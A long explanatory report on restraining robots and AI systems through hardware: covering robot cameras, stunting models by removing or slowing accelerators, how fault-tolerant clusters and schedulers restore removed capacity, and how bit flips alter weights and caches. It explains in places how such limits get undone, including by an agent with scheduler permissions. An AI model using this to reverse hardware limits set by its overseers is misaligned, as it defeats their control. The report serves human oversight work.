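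A simpler detector that looked only for old or repeated images did badly. When both cameras ran three frames late, it paused the robot so persistently that no task succeeded. The robot completed 76.2% of tasks without any protection and 86.0% with the full system. When the cameras froze, the simple detector held the robot still for almost all of the remaining time but never ended the task. Yu and colleagues counted all of these attempts as unprotected failures, so the contrast with their own system depends partly on how they defined failure.

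Their "safe stop" suppresses movement commands but does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision. It is closest to a category 2 stop, in which the motors stay powered. They have not tested it on a physical robot, where someone could bump the camera and make the detector's calculations wrong.

Detectors in cars have failed in simpler ways. A United Nations vehicle regulation requires a car to warn the driver and prevent automatic lane changes if something blocks one of its side cameras. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a recall of cars that did neither in some circumstances. The network that detects blocked cameras ran on the side-pillar cameras only if the owner had turned on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Without FSD on, covering one of these cameras might not have triggered a warning.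 Tesla argued that the cars were still safe because the other cameras' views overlap, but its approval under the regulation required it to assess each camera separately.

Detecting impaired sensors matters even more when a machine has no other kind of sensor to use instead. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla introduced software to detect impaired camera vision when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA has identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found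 that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These findings don't establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", but its letter doesn't describe the document's contents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asked for information that anyone planning to cover a sensor on a moving machine needs: how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

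### Spare sensors, retraining and records

A second camera helps only if the model has learned to use it. When Suh and colleagues made the objects invisible to the wrist camera but left them in full view of the scene camera, the two models completed between 0% and 2.7% of their tasks.

Proprioception, the robot's sense of its arm's position, is a more useful backup in some cases. With the wrist camera black from the start, π0.5 completed 21.3% of its simulated tasks with proprioception and none without it. When the wrist camera froze instead, proprioception didn't help, and the robot touched the wrong objects in 19.5% of steps, compared with 12.6% without proprioception. Proprioception may have kept the robot moving without giving it information about what was in the way.

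When the cameras work, models may hardly use the arm position reported to them. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models through 881,500 simulated attempts while changing only the robot's hardware. Adding errors to the reported position made no difference to average success. But in a separate test on one model, a 2 cm error in the position that the joint controller uses cut success from 96% to 47%, because the arm itself moved wrongly. An engineer who disconnects a joint sensor could therefore disturb the controller much more than the model.

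Retraining can make a model much less dependent on one camera. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on examples in which a fifth of the pictures from one camera were black. Its success rate with a black scene camera rose from about 22% to 95%. With frozen images, success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% for the scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% for the wrist camera. In a version of the model without proprioception, training with a black wrist camera reduced excessive joint speeds when that camera froze, but contact with the wrong objects rose from 5.9% of steps to 10.0%.

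In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the robot-control model π0.5 to produce the same movement from two pictures of the same moment taken from different positions. Success with moved cameras rose from 16.8% to 87.2% in simulation, and from 53.3% to 74.4% on a real robot with a camera in a new place. Much of the simulated gain came from seeing more camera positions, since training on the same pictures without requiring the movements to match reached 79.8%. Li and colleagues instead had π0 estimate the camera's position from each picture, which raised its success after a 15-degree camera shift from 16.0% to 29.3%.

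Training on images does not help with changes that the images don't show. One fault that Cui and colleagues introduced, a calibration error, rotated every movement command by up to 25 degrees. The error did not affect the camera image until the arm moved. A model trained on many altered views did better than its predecessor when the scene camera moved (79% against 59%), but no better with the calibration error (66% against 67%).

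Recording the change could deal with this fault. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with every command rotated back by the same angle, and the demonstrations worked about as often as they did on an unaltered robot. If a technician measures the error and enters it in the configuration, the software can correct it with simple arithmetic. Tesla's entry for the radar needs only a part name or NONE, but an entry for a camera on a new bracket would have to include the camera's new position and angle, and the software would have to use them. Most of the models in these experiments have no input for this information.

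### Altering sensors to restrain a machine

Covering a robot's wrist camera can leave it almost unable to pick anything up, but the arm can still swing and press as hard as before. A person who wants to restrain the robot should therefore stop it first, with a category 0 or category 1 stop if the machine can make one safely, and alter the sensors after the motors have lost power. Removing a camera at that point is a reasonable way to limit what the robot can do when somebody restarts it.

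If a person can reach a camera but not the stop button, covering the lens is probably safer than freezing the picture, judging by the forces and speeds that Suh and colleagues recorded. A robot that is holding something may still drop it. The effect of unplugging the camera is harder to predict because, depending on the software, the model may receive a black image, an error or the last picture repeatedly. Staff can find out which by testing the robot in an empty, fenced area. They also need to know which sensors trigger the robot's protective stops, so that nobody disables one of those by mistake.

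Retraining weakens this form of control. The version of π0.5 that was retrained to work with a black image from its scene camera performed almost normally without that view. This is useful in a factory when a light fails, but it also means that covering the camera may no longer stop the robot. Staff who rely on covering a sensor would have to test whether this still works after any update that makes a model more tolerant of faults.

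For an AI agent that works with text, the nearest equivalent is disconnecting a data feed. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a warehouse and reads the stock level every hour. If an engineer disconnects the feed and the agent receives an error, it may stop ordering or look for the figure somewhere else. If the software instead returns the last stored figure, say three boxes, the agent could order more boxes every hour even after the delivery has arrived. As with the robot, the engineer should first remove the agent's ability to act, here by cancelling its permission to place orders, and then disconnect the feed. A time stamp on every figure would make an old one easier to detect, and a note in the agent's instructions that the feed is off would serve the same purpose as Tesla's NONE.

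## Removing or slowing processors to limit what a system can do

People can limit how much computing a model does by taking out processors, slowing them down or leaving it less memory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such measures "stunting" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. IEET, an American think tank, lists slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as examples in its summary of the book. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes stunting only as running an AI on inferior hardware.

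Bostrom doubted that anyone could easily judge how much to stunt an AI. If people stunt it too much, it becomes an ordinary program of little use, and if they stunt it too little, it may overcome the handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that somebody less careful could overtake the stunted AI with an unrestricted one. Stunting would then only gain time, though the notes allow that people could use that time to find something better.

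This dilemma assumes that an AI becomes gradually less capable as its hardware shrinks, which is mostly untrue of today's language models. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed restricting an AI's memory, clock speed or electricity, but acknowledged that an AI held to human speed might still think far better than any human. Bostrom had already distinguished systems that outdo people by being faster, by combining many smaller systems or by thinking better. The quality of a language model's thinking depends mostly on its weights, which removing processors doesn't change.

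### Removing one accelerator out of 8,000

Suppose a service runs 1,000 replicas of a model, each on eight accelerators, and an engineer removes one accelerator. The replica using it stops, which leaves its other seven accelerators idle and reduces the service's capacity by 0.1%. The remaining 999 replicas have the same weights and software, so their answers don't change. Users whose conversations were on the stopped replica have to wait while another replica recomputes their key-value cache. Other users are unlikely to notice unless the service was already full.

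The effect of removing more cards depends heavily on where they come from. The engineer could halve the service by pulling all 4,000 cards from 500 servers. Pulling just one card from each of those servers would also stop 500 replicas, while removing only 500 cards, or 6% of the hardware. The operators could in principle regroup the 3,500 stranded cards into 437 new replicas, but these might be slow because cards in different servers usually lack the fast links that cards in the same server share.

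Either way, the remaining replicas answer as well as before, but users wait longer. Answers get worse only if the operator responds to the shortage by sending some users to a smaller model.

Some replicas use many more than eight accelerators. Many of the biggest models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Operators often spread the experts over dozens of GPUs. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that one failure normally stops the whole group. Removing a GPU therefore does not usually leave a working model with gaps in its abilities, which would be stunting in Bostrom's sense.

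Sun and colleagues also do not let the remaining GPUs continue without the missing experts, because the service would no longer be running the intended model. Their software first restores the lost experts from copies on other GPUs or in the host's memory. After losing one GPU, the service paused for 11 seconds, ran at reduced capacity, and paused for another 8 seconds when the GPU came back. An ordinary full restart took 348 seconds. When they disabled 16 GPUs at once, the pauses lasted no longer than about 21 seconds.

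### Slowing the model down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a slower processor leaves them less room to reason before a deadline. At 100 tokens a second, a model can produce

100 × 60 = 6,000 tokens

in a minute. At 50 tokens a second, close to the speed that Nourai and Bastani measured for Kimi K2, it can produce 3,000.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how a difference of this kind affects the answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. If the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they forced it to answer when it reached the reasoning limit. The table gives their results, with the time each amount of reasoning would take at the two speeds.

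| Reasoning tokens allowed | Time at 100 tokens a second | Time at 50 tokens a second | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 46.5% |
| 6,000 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 50.2% |
| 8,000 | 80 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 54.9% |

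With a one-minute deadline, halving the speed would reduce the score from about 50% to between 38% and 47%. With a deadline of 2 minutes 40 seconds, it would lower the score by about one percentage point, less than one problem out of 60. The score even fell slightly between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. In one case, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens but later changed its answer to 198, so a slower processor would have stopped it while its answer was still correct.

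Other models' scores depend more heavily on the token limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 20.0% of 30 AIME problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, 53.3% with 8,000 and 93.3% with 16,000. Raising the limit to 32,000 made no difference, because the model used only about 8,300 tokens on average. Part of the steep rise probably comes from unfinished answers at the lower limits. Another model tested, Qwen3-Next, reached the 4,000-token limit on every AIME problem and got none right.

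Slower processing may not affect performance on easier questions at all. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models on a medium setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens, at most a fifth of their limit. Even at 50 tokens a second, 1,611 tokens take only 32 seconds. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers turned reasoning on, then hardly changed as they allowed more of it.

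All these losses depend on a deadline. Without one, a model at half speed gives the same answer but takes twice as long. A robot's deadline comes from the physical world, while a chatbot's may be only how long the user is willing to wait.

Slowing an agent gives the people watching it more time to respond. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to rule out a false alarm, an agent running at 100 tokens a second could write 180,000 tokens, or 90,000 at half the speed. The gain is smaller if the agent spends most of its time waiting for web pages or for programs on other machines, because those waits stay the same length.

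An engineer can slow a GPU by lowering its clock speed or power limit, and some of the stop circuits that researchers have designed could do this without software. Halving the speed of the arithmetic may slow the replies by much less than half, because reading the weights from memory for each token often takes longer than the arithmetic. Anyone relying on a speed limit should measure the tokens per second after applying it.

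### Leaving less memory for the conversation

A shortage of memory can make individual answers worse, because it limits how much text the model can use. Most of this memory goes to the key-value cache. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon*, describe it as a store of keys and values for every token so far. The model compares each new token with the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses their values. Each layer of the model has its own keys and values, and divides them among several heads, which work in parallel. The size of the cache is therefore

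bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. For a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, storing each number in 2 bytes, this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token.

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, then needs

327,680 × 100,000 ≈ 32.8 billion bytes, or about 33 GB.

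Suppose a replica has 100 GB free once it has loaded its weights, enough for three long conversations. The memory is part of the accelerator, so staff can't unplug half of it, but they could restart the replica on fewer or smaller cards. If that left 50 GB, the replica could hold one long conversation and part of another. The software would make the other users wait, or discard parts of the cache and recompute them later, which would slow the answers without making them worse.

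If only 20 GB were left, the replica could hold about 61,000 tokens. A 100,000-token contract would no longer fit, so the software would have to refuse it or drop part of it. An answer based on three fifths of the contract could easily be wrong and might sound as confident as a correct one.

Operators can get around this limit in several ways. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would double the capacity to 122,000 tokens, so the contract would fit again. Operators can also move part of the cache to the host's memory. An agent can keep notes in a file and restart with a shorter text. Newer models may also need less memory. The model in this example would need 328 GB for a million tokens, whereas AMD's estimate for Kimi K3 is about 120 GB across eight GPUs.

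If the remaining cards can't hold the model's weights, the model doesn't start. The operator might then load a more compressed version or a smaller model. That would be stunting much as Bostrom described it, but the operator would have caused it by changing the weights, and capability would drop suddenly.

### How systems survive missing parts

Accelerators often fail without anyone touching them. Zhang and colleagues consider a service with 40 servers and 320 GPUs, in which each server works 99.5% of the time. The chance that at least one server is down at any moment is

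1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

Operators therefore have good reason to build services that keep working when they lose parts. Tarragon, built by Zhang and colleagues, keeps spare copies of the experts in unused GPU memory and continually backs up each conversation's key-value cache. When a GPU fails, healthy GPUs take over its work. This reduced the interruption from about 64 seconds to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. An engineer who pulled a card out of such a service might interrupt a user's reply for less than a second.

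Training jobs are more fragile because all their GPUs normally work in step. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, start with a GPU that fails once in about 80,000 hours, or nine years. In a cluster of 16,000, a GPU would fail every

80,000 ÷ 16,000 = 5 hours.

Drives, cables and software fail too, and the 16,384-GPU cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 broke down about every three hours. After a failure, the job usually goes through four steps:

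1. **Detection.** A controller stops receiving a machine's regular signal, or the other GPUs give up waiting for it. A common communication library waits ten minutes by default.
2. **Replacement.** The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, picks a substitute. A warm standby, a spare machine that is already running, saves most of the time.
3. **Reconnection.** The GPUs set up their links to one another again.
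4. **Restart.** The machines load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Zhao and colleagues overlapped several of these steps and kept a copy of each machine's latest state in a neighbouring machine's memory. On 128 GPUs, this cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29.

Meta faced the same problem at a much larger scale. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a job of that size suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If every GPU has to stop for ten minutes after each failure, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to training. Meta's engineers therefore divided the job into replicas of thousands of GPUs, each training on part of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the others continue. Once repaired, the replica copies their current state and rejoins them.

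In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, the pause for the whole job fell to three minutes, and useful training time rose to 80%. In an experiment with 256 GPUs, the interruptions had no significant effect on the finished model's quality. Pulling one card out of Meta's cluster would therefore idle thousands of GPUs for a while, but training would continue and produce much the same model.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indicates how routine these failures are. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, ByteDance's software identified 38,236 explicit failures, which came with a clear error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a job that hangs. In only 76 incidents was the symptom an unavailable GPU, which is probably how a removed card would appear.

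If simpler checks fail, ByteDance's software removes a whole group of suspect machines without first finding the exact cause, and replaces them with standby machines that have already run self-tests. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

The kind of intervention also matters. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require a repair or a new part. The system it describes keeps the model's state in memory when a training program crashes, and has a second copy of the program ready on the same machine. In tests on 6 and 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing methods. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, productive time was above 95%, though nobody has run Leto at that scale.

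If an engineer tried to stop a job by ending one of the job's programs, Leto would quickly undo the attempt. It couldn't do so if somebody had removed a card, because the saved state might have gone with it. The job would then need a checkpoint and a spare machine, as it would without Leto.

### Making a removal last

The recovery software detects only that a machine has stopped responding, so it reacts the same way whether a card has burned out or an engineer has removed it. Suppose a training cluster has 50 spare servers and an engineer pulls a card at 2:00 to slow the training. ByteDance's system typically needs about a minute to detect an explicit failure and 2 to 15 minutes to locate it, so by 2:20 the job could be back at full speed with 49 spares. The engineer would have to disable another 49 servers before the job permanently lost any capacity.

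If Kubernetes is set to keep all 1,000 replicas of the service running, it will replace a removed replica wherever eight suitable accelerators are free. For the removal to reduce the number running, staff have to lower the setting to 999 and mark the server as closed to new work. For a training job, they have to reduce the number of machines it may use and withdraw the spares.

Staff should also record that the card was removed on purpose. Meta's tool for finding the machine that is delaying a training job identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberate failures. A removal is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed, but a technician who doesn't know it was intentional may soon replace the card. The scheduler needs a way to mark the card as intentionally absent, much as Tesla's technicians enter NONE for a disconnected radar.

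A limit on processors depends partly on software, even when people impose it by hand. Any person or AI agent with permission to edit the scheduler's settings can remove the limit. Locking up the spare cards helps only if the scheduler has no idle machines elsewhere to use.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, doubts that people should focus on stunting AI systems. If an AI improved itself very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence fast enough, so the restrictions would have to be in place beforehand. If it improved slowly, people would also have time to restrict what it may do and know. A stunted system with access to dangerous equipment could still cause harm by following a known procedure.

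Luuk supports the argument with a simulation in which programs search for useful discoveries among many useless ones, and more intelligent programs are more likely to choose well. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent program finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. This result follows largely from the design, since every program had to wait equally long for approval. Lower intelligence also delayed progress in every scenario, so the simulation doesn't show that stunting is useless. But the point about permissions holds for ordinary agents, since cancelling one agent's password to a payment system limits it more precisely than removing processors that thousands of other users share.

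### When new hardware adds capability

A hardware upgrade can make a system more capable even if nobody changes its weights. If new accelerators double a model's speed from 100 to 200 tokens a second, it can use 12,000 tokens in a minute instead of 6,000. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, that increase in tokens raised DeepSeek-R1-32B's score from 50.2% to 55.8%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about half of the AIME problems with 8,000 tokens and nearly all of them with 16,000. A safety test with a time limit could therefore miss an ability that appears after the next upgrade. Staff can repeat the test after each upgrade, or allow the model far more tokens from the start than the current machines can produce within the time limit.

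Faster processing improves a system's answers only up to a point. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that accuracy rose with the computing spent on each question and then levelled off, sooner on easy mathematics than on hard. Past that point, more computing didn't help with problems too hard for the model.

Extra memory can bring a bigger change because it lets the operator load a different model. Eight 96 GB cards can barely run a compressed Kimi K2. Eight cards with three times the memory can run Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many weights. Extra cards of the same kind let the operator run more copies of the model, and so more agents at once, without making each agent more capable.

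*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hard legal caps on the computing power companies may use to train and run AI systems, enforced partly by security features in the chips. If the caps applied to everyone, the objection that an unrestricted AI will overtake a restricted one would not apply.

A fixed cap on computing restricts a system less as its software improves. Zeng and colleagues retrained Qwen-8B, a small open model, to leave out low-value parts of its reasoning. Its average answer on four sets of mathematics problems shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.7%. At 50 tokens a second, the average answer would take about half a minute instead of two minutes. If an engineer had halved the model's speed to restrain it, the retrained model would still answer in about one minute, half the time the original took at full speed.

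## Altering the stored model through its hardware

Slowing or removing processors does not change a model's weights. But the weights are stored as patterns of electric charge in memory chips, so disturbing the charge changes the model. Altering the memory can change how the model behaves, but it is far more likely to introduce mistakes than to correct them.

### How memory holds a weight

Many models keep each weight in bfloat16, a number format that uses 16 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). As *RangeGuard* (2026) explains, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and seven give a fraction. The format works like scientific notation, with powers of two instead of powers of ten:

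value = ± (1 + fraction ÷ 128) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126 and its stored fraction is 64. Memory holds it as 0 01111110 1000000. The table shows what happens if one of these bits flips.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.7539, a change of about 0.004 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
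| Second-highest exponent bit | About 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | About 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row, the flip adds 128 to the exponent, which gives 1.5 × 2¹²⁷. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights of a typical model. Flipping that bit usually multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. If the weight is 1 or more, the result is infinity or an invalid number.

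At each step, a model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. One enormous weight dominates the sum, whereas a weight that shrinks almost to zero removes only its own contribution. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that errors in the fraction bits stay within a fixed range, while errors in the exponent bits grow extremely fast with the position of the bit.

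### What random errors do to a model

Bits occasionally flip by accident, for instance when a high-energy particle hits a chip. Researchers simulate these errors by flipping bits in software and observing how the model behaves. These experiments are also the best available guide to the effects of physically disturbing the memory.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of tasks. In each trial they flipped a single random bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. When a weight error was present from the start of prefill, the models' average score on a programming test fell from 42.4% to 38.2%, a net loss of about one correct program in ten. This is a large effect for one bit, since even the smallest model has about 60 billion bits of weights. Losses were smaller on school mathematics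 (61.2% to 59.3%) and on yes-or-no questions (83.7% to 82.1%). Errors sometimes made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

When Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of an intermediate result, one model's score on the yes-or-no questions dropped to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left the score at 80% or more. They did not repeat this test on stored weights, but the same flip would change a weight in the same format by the same factor.

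The damage also depends on where in the model the error occurs. Later layers often correct an error in an early or middle layer, but few layers remain to correct one in the last three or four. In a mixture of experts, an error in an expert that the router doesn't pick has no effect. A weight error lowered such a model's score on a set of science questions by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a similar model without experts. The router is more fragile, because one error there can send tokens to the wrong experts, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

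Training seems to be sensitive to the same bits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes tests on a very small model in which only exponent errors had a measurable effect. Errors in the higher exponent bits made the model produce invalid numbers.

### How often an error is silent

Staff can tell from a crash that something is wrong, but some errors give no such warning. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by flipping bits in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is working on. They tested six small models, with 4,000 runs for each. The share of runs that crashed or gave a different output was 21.7% with one flipped bit and 85.6% with eight.

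When the error was in a low bit, about 17% of runs crashed and fewer than 1% gave a different output without warning. The highest exponent bit was the exception, where errors changed the output without warning in up to 24% of runs. In one example, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷ because the error multiplied it by 2¹²⁸, as in the table above.

The type of instruction mattered too. Instructions that calculate memory addresses were among the most fragile, because a wrong address can crash the program by making it read memory it isn't allowed to access. Additions and matrix multiplications, which make up much of a model's work, were among the least fragile. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors and found that 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. A weight is a number, so altering one would probably have silent effects rather than crash the program.

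Staff who check only a model's final answers can miss a silent error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a test on a medical model with 8 billion weights, using 43 exam questions that it normally answered correctly. Bit flips in the lower 24 bits of a running total had no effect. Flips in the higher bits made the chosen answer wrong in 5.8% of trials but changed the text of the response in 84.9%.

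### Errors in a shared key-value cache

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) measures how often a changed response is also worse when the error is in the key-value cache. Many services begin every conversation with the same instructions, known as a system prompt. To save work, the software keeps one copy of the processed prompt in GPU memory and uses it for every conversation. An error in that copy reaches every user until the software discards it.

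The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model and flipped one bit at a time at 30 random places in the shared cache. The table gives the results for the highest fraction bit, counting only responses that were correct before the flip. The results for the sign bit were much the same.

| Task | Responses that changed | Responses that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
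| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A programming problem can be solved in several ways, so a different program often still works, but a trivia answer is only a few words long and changing it usually makes it wrong. The 59% is somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, the figure was 47%. The harm fell almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In the trivia test, these were 11% of the questions and accounted for all the harm.

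A fourth task is particularly relevant to anyone hoping to make a model more careful. Its system prompt told the model to refuse requests for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused at least one request but then made a medical claim. This happened in only 12 of 2,670 trials, on two of the questions. Still, these random changes to memory weakened a safety rule without making the model look broken.

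The wrong responses looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the memory instead of the output. The software would calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the cached data, and check it before each use. This caught all 120 errors in their earlier tests, reported in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). That paper covers all 16 bit positions and found that only flips in the highest exponent bit seriously degraded the text.

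### Finding and repairing damaged weights

Many memory systems use error correction, which stores a few extra bits with each group of data. These bits let the hardware correct one wrong bit in the group and detect two, but three can go unnoticed. Some cloud providers leave error correction off because it uses memory and slows the GPU. Where it is on, the hardware might reverse an engineer's change to a single bit.

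Checking the model's arithmetic catches only the larger errors. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports tests in which a check on matrix multiplications caught most exponent errors and slightly fewer sign errors. It rarely caught errors in the high fraction bits and never caught those in the low ones, because they can't be distinguished from ordinary rounding differences. Stored weights have no rounding differences because they should not change at all, so comparing their checksum with one from a clean copy can reveal even a tiny alteration.

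*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) presents ways to locate a damaged weight, both with and without a clean copy, and tests them on two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. Models like Llama pass each token through a series of blocks, or groups of layers, and each block adds its output to a running result.

With a clean copy, the search has three steps:

1. **Find the block.** Run the same text through both copies and compare the results after each block. They match until the damaged block, then diverge.
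2. **Find the tensor.** Within that block, see which part diverges, then compare checksums of its tensors.
3. **Find the weight.** Compare the mismatched tensors number by number.

For a typical 16-block model, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged tensor with the clean one restored the model's full accuracy in every test.

Without a clean copy, Karamat and colleagues turned each block's contribution up and down, one block at a time. This made little difference for a healthy block, but turning the damaged block up made the model clearly worse, and turning it down made the model better. They then switched the damaged block off entirely. The smaller model, with 3 billion weights, scored 61% on a broad multiple-choice test before the damage, 3.2% after it, and 51% with the block switched off. The larger model's scores were 69%, 3.9% and 56%.

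Karamat and colleagues deliberately chose harmful bits, so flipping one did far more damage than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which chose bits at random. The two groups also disagree about compressed models that store weights as integers. Huang and colleagues found that models with integer weights recovered best from errors and those with bfloat16 weights recovered worst, while Karamat and colleagues used 8-bit weights because they expected each flip to matter more. Both could be right, since a few errors can be very damaging even in a format that tolerates most of them.

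### Why altering memory rarely steers a model

An engineer who wanted to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice by altering its memory would not know which weights to change or by how much. Training spreads each ability over a great many weights, and each weight usually contributes to many abilities, so no part of the memory holds only medical knowledge. Researchers understand the function of only a small part of a large model's weights, and a model such as Kimi K3 has trillions of them.

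The repairs to Llama give some idea of how widely abilities are spread through a model. Each model kept most of its accuracy without an entire block. Karamat and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring blocks doing similar work. Disabling part of the memory could therefore leave the medical advice mostly unchanged, or make the model worse at everything.

The engineer also has no tool for resetting a single weight by hand, because most data-centre accelerators keep their memory in stacks inside the same sealed package as the processor. Heat or an unstable voltage might flip bits, but the engineer couldn't choose which ones. Researchers have shown that changing carefully chosen bits can alter a model's behaviour in intended ways, but for an engineer with legitimate access, loading different weights is easier and safer.

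| | Disturbing the memory | Loading different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on behaviour | Mostly unpredictable | Staff can test it beforehand |
| Copies affected | One replica | Every replica that loads the new version |
| After a restart | The original weights return | The new weights remain |
| How to undo it | Reload a clean checkpoint | Load the previous version |

To correct the medical advice, staff could train the model further on examples of good answers, test the result and save it as a new checkpoint. They would then restart the replicas a few at a time to keep the service available. For a model as large as Kimi K3, each restart might take tens of minutes. Staff could use less computation by training an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main model's output. Retraining can have its own side effects, but staff can look for them before any user sees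 the new version.

If the only copy of the checkpoint is on a drive in the building, anyone who replaces the drive can choose which model loads at the next restart. The running model would not change until then. Staff could detect the substitution with a checksum of the original checkpoint, provided they had stored the checksum elsewhere.

### Reprogrammable chips and chips built around one model

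A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It contains many small lookup tables, which give an output for each combination of inputs, and switches that connect them. A configuration file sets the tables and switches, so changing the file can change the machine's circuitry as well as its numbers, usually within seconds.

A typical lookup table in an FPGA has six inputs and holds 2⁶ = 64 bits. Flipping one of these bits gives the wrong output for one of the 64 input combinations, while flipping a bit that controls a switch can disconnect part of the circuit. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a nearby storage chip. A technician who reprograms that chip decides what the FPGA will do when it next starts. But the technician still needs a complete, working design, and can know how to load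 one without knowing which bits would make a model more careful.

The Canadian company Taalas instead builds the model into the chip's circuitry. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which describes an open-source tool for designing similar chips, explains that the weights are in read-only memory, whose contents depend on the pattern of metal connections. To change the model, the manufacturer has to change two of the masks, the stencils used to form the layers of a chip. The key-value cache remains in writable memory.

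A model fixed in a chip can be very fast. Ljubisa Bajic, co-founder of Taalas, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for one user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. He says the company can turn a new model into a chip in two months. Customers can still change the maximum length of text and add adapters. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a compromise, a chip that is designed for one type of model but can load new weights as long as the new model has the same structure.

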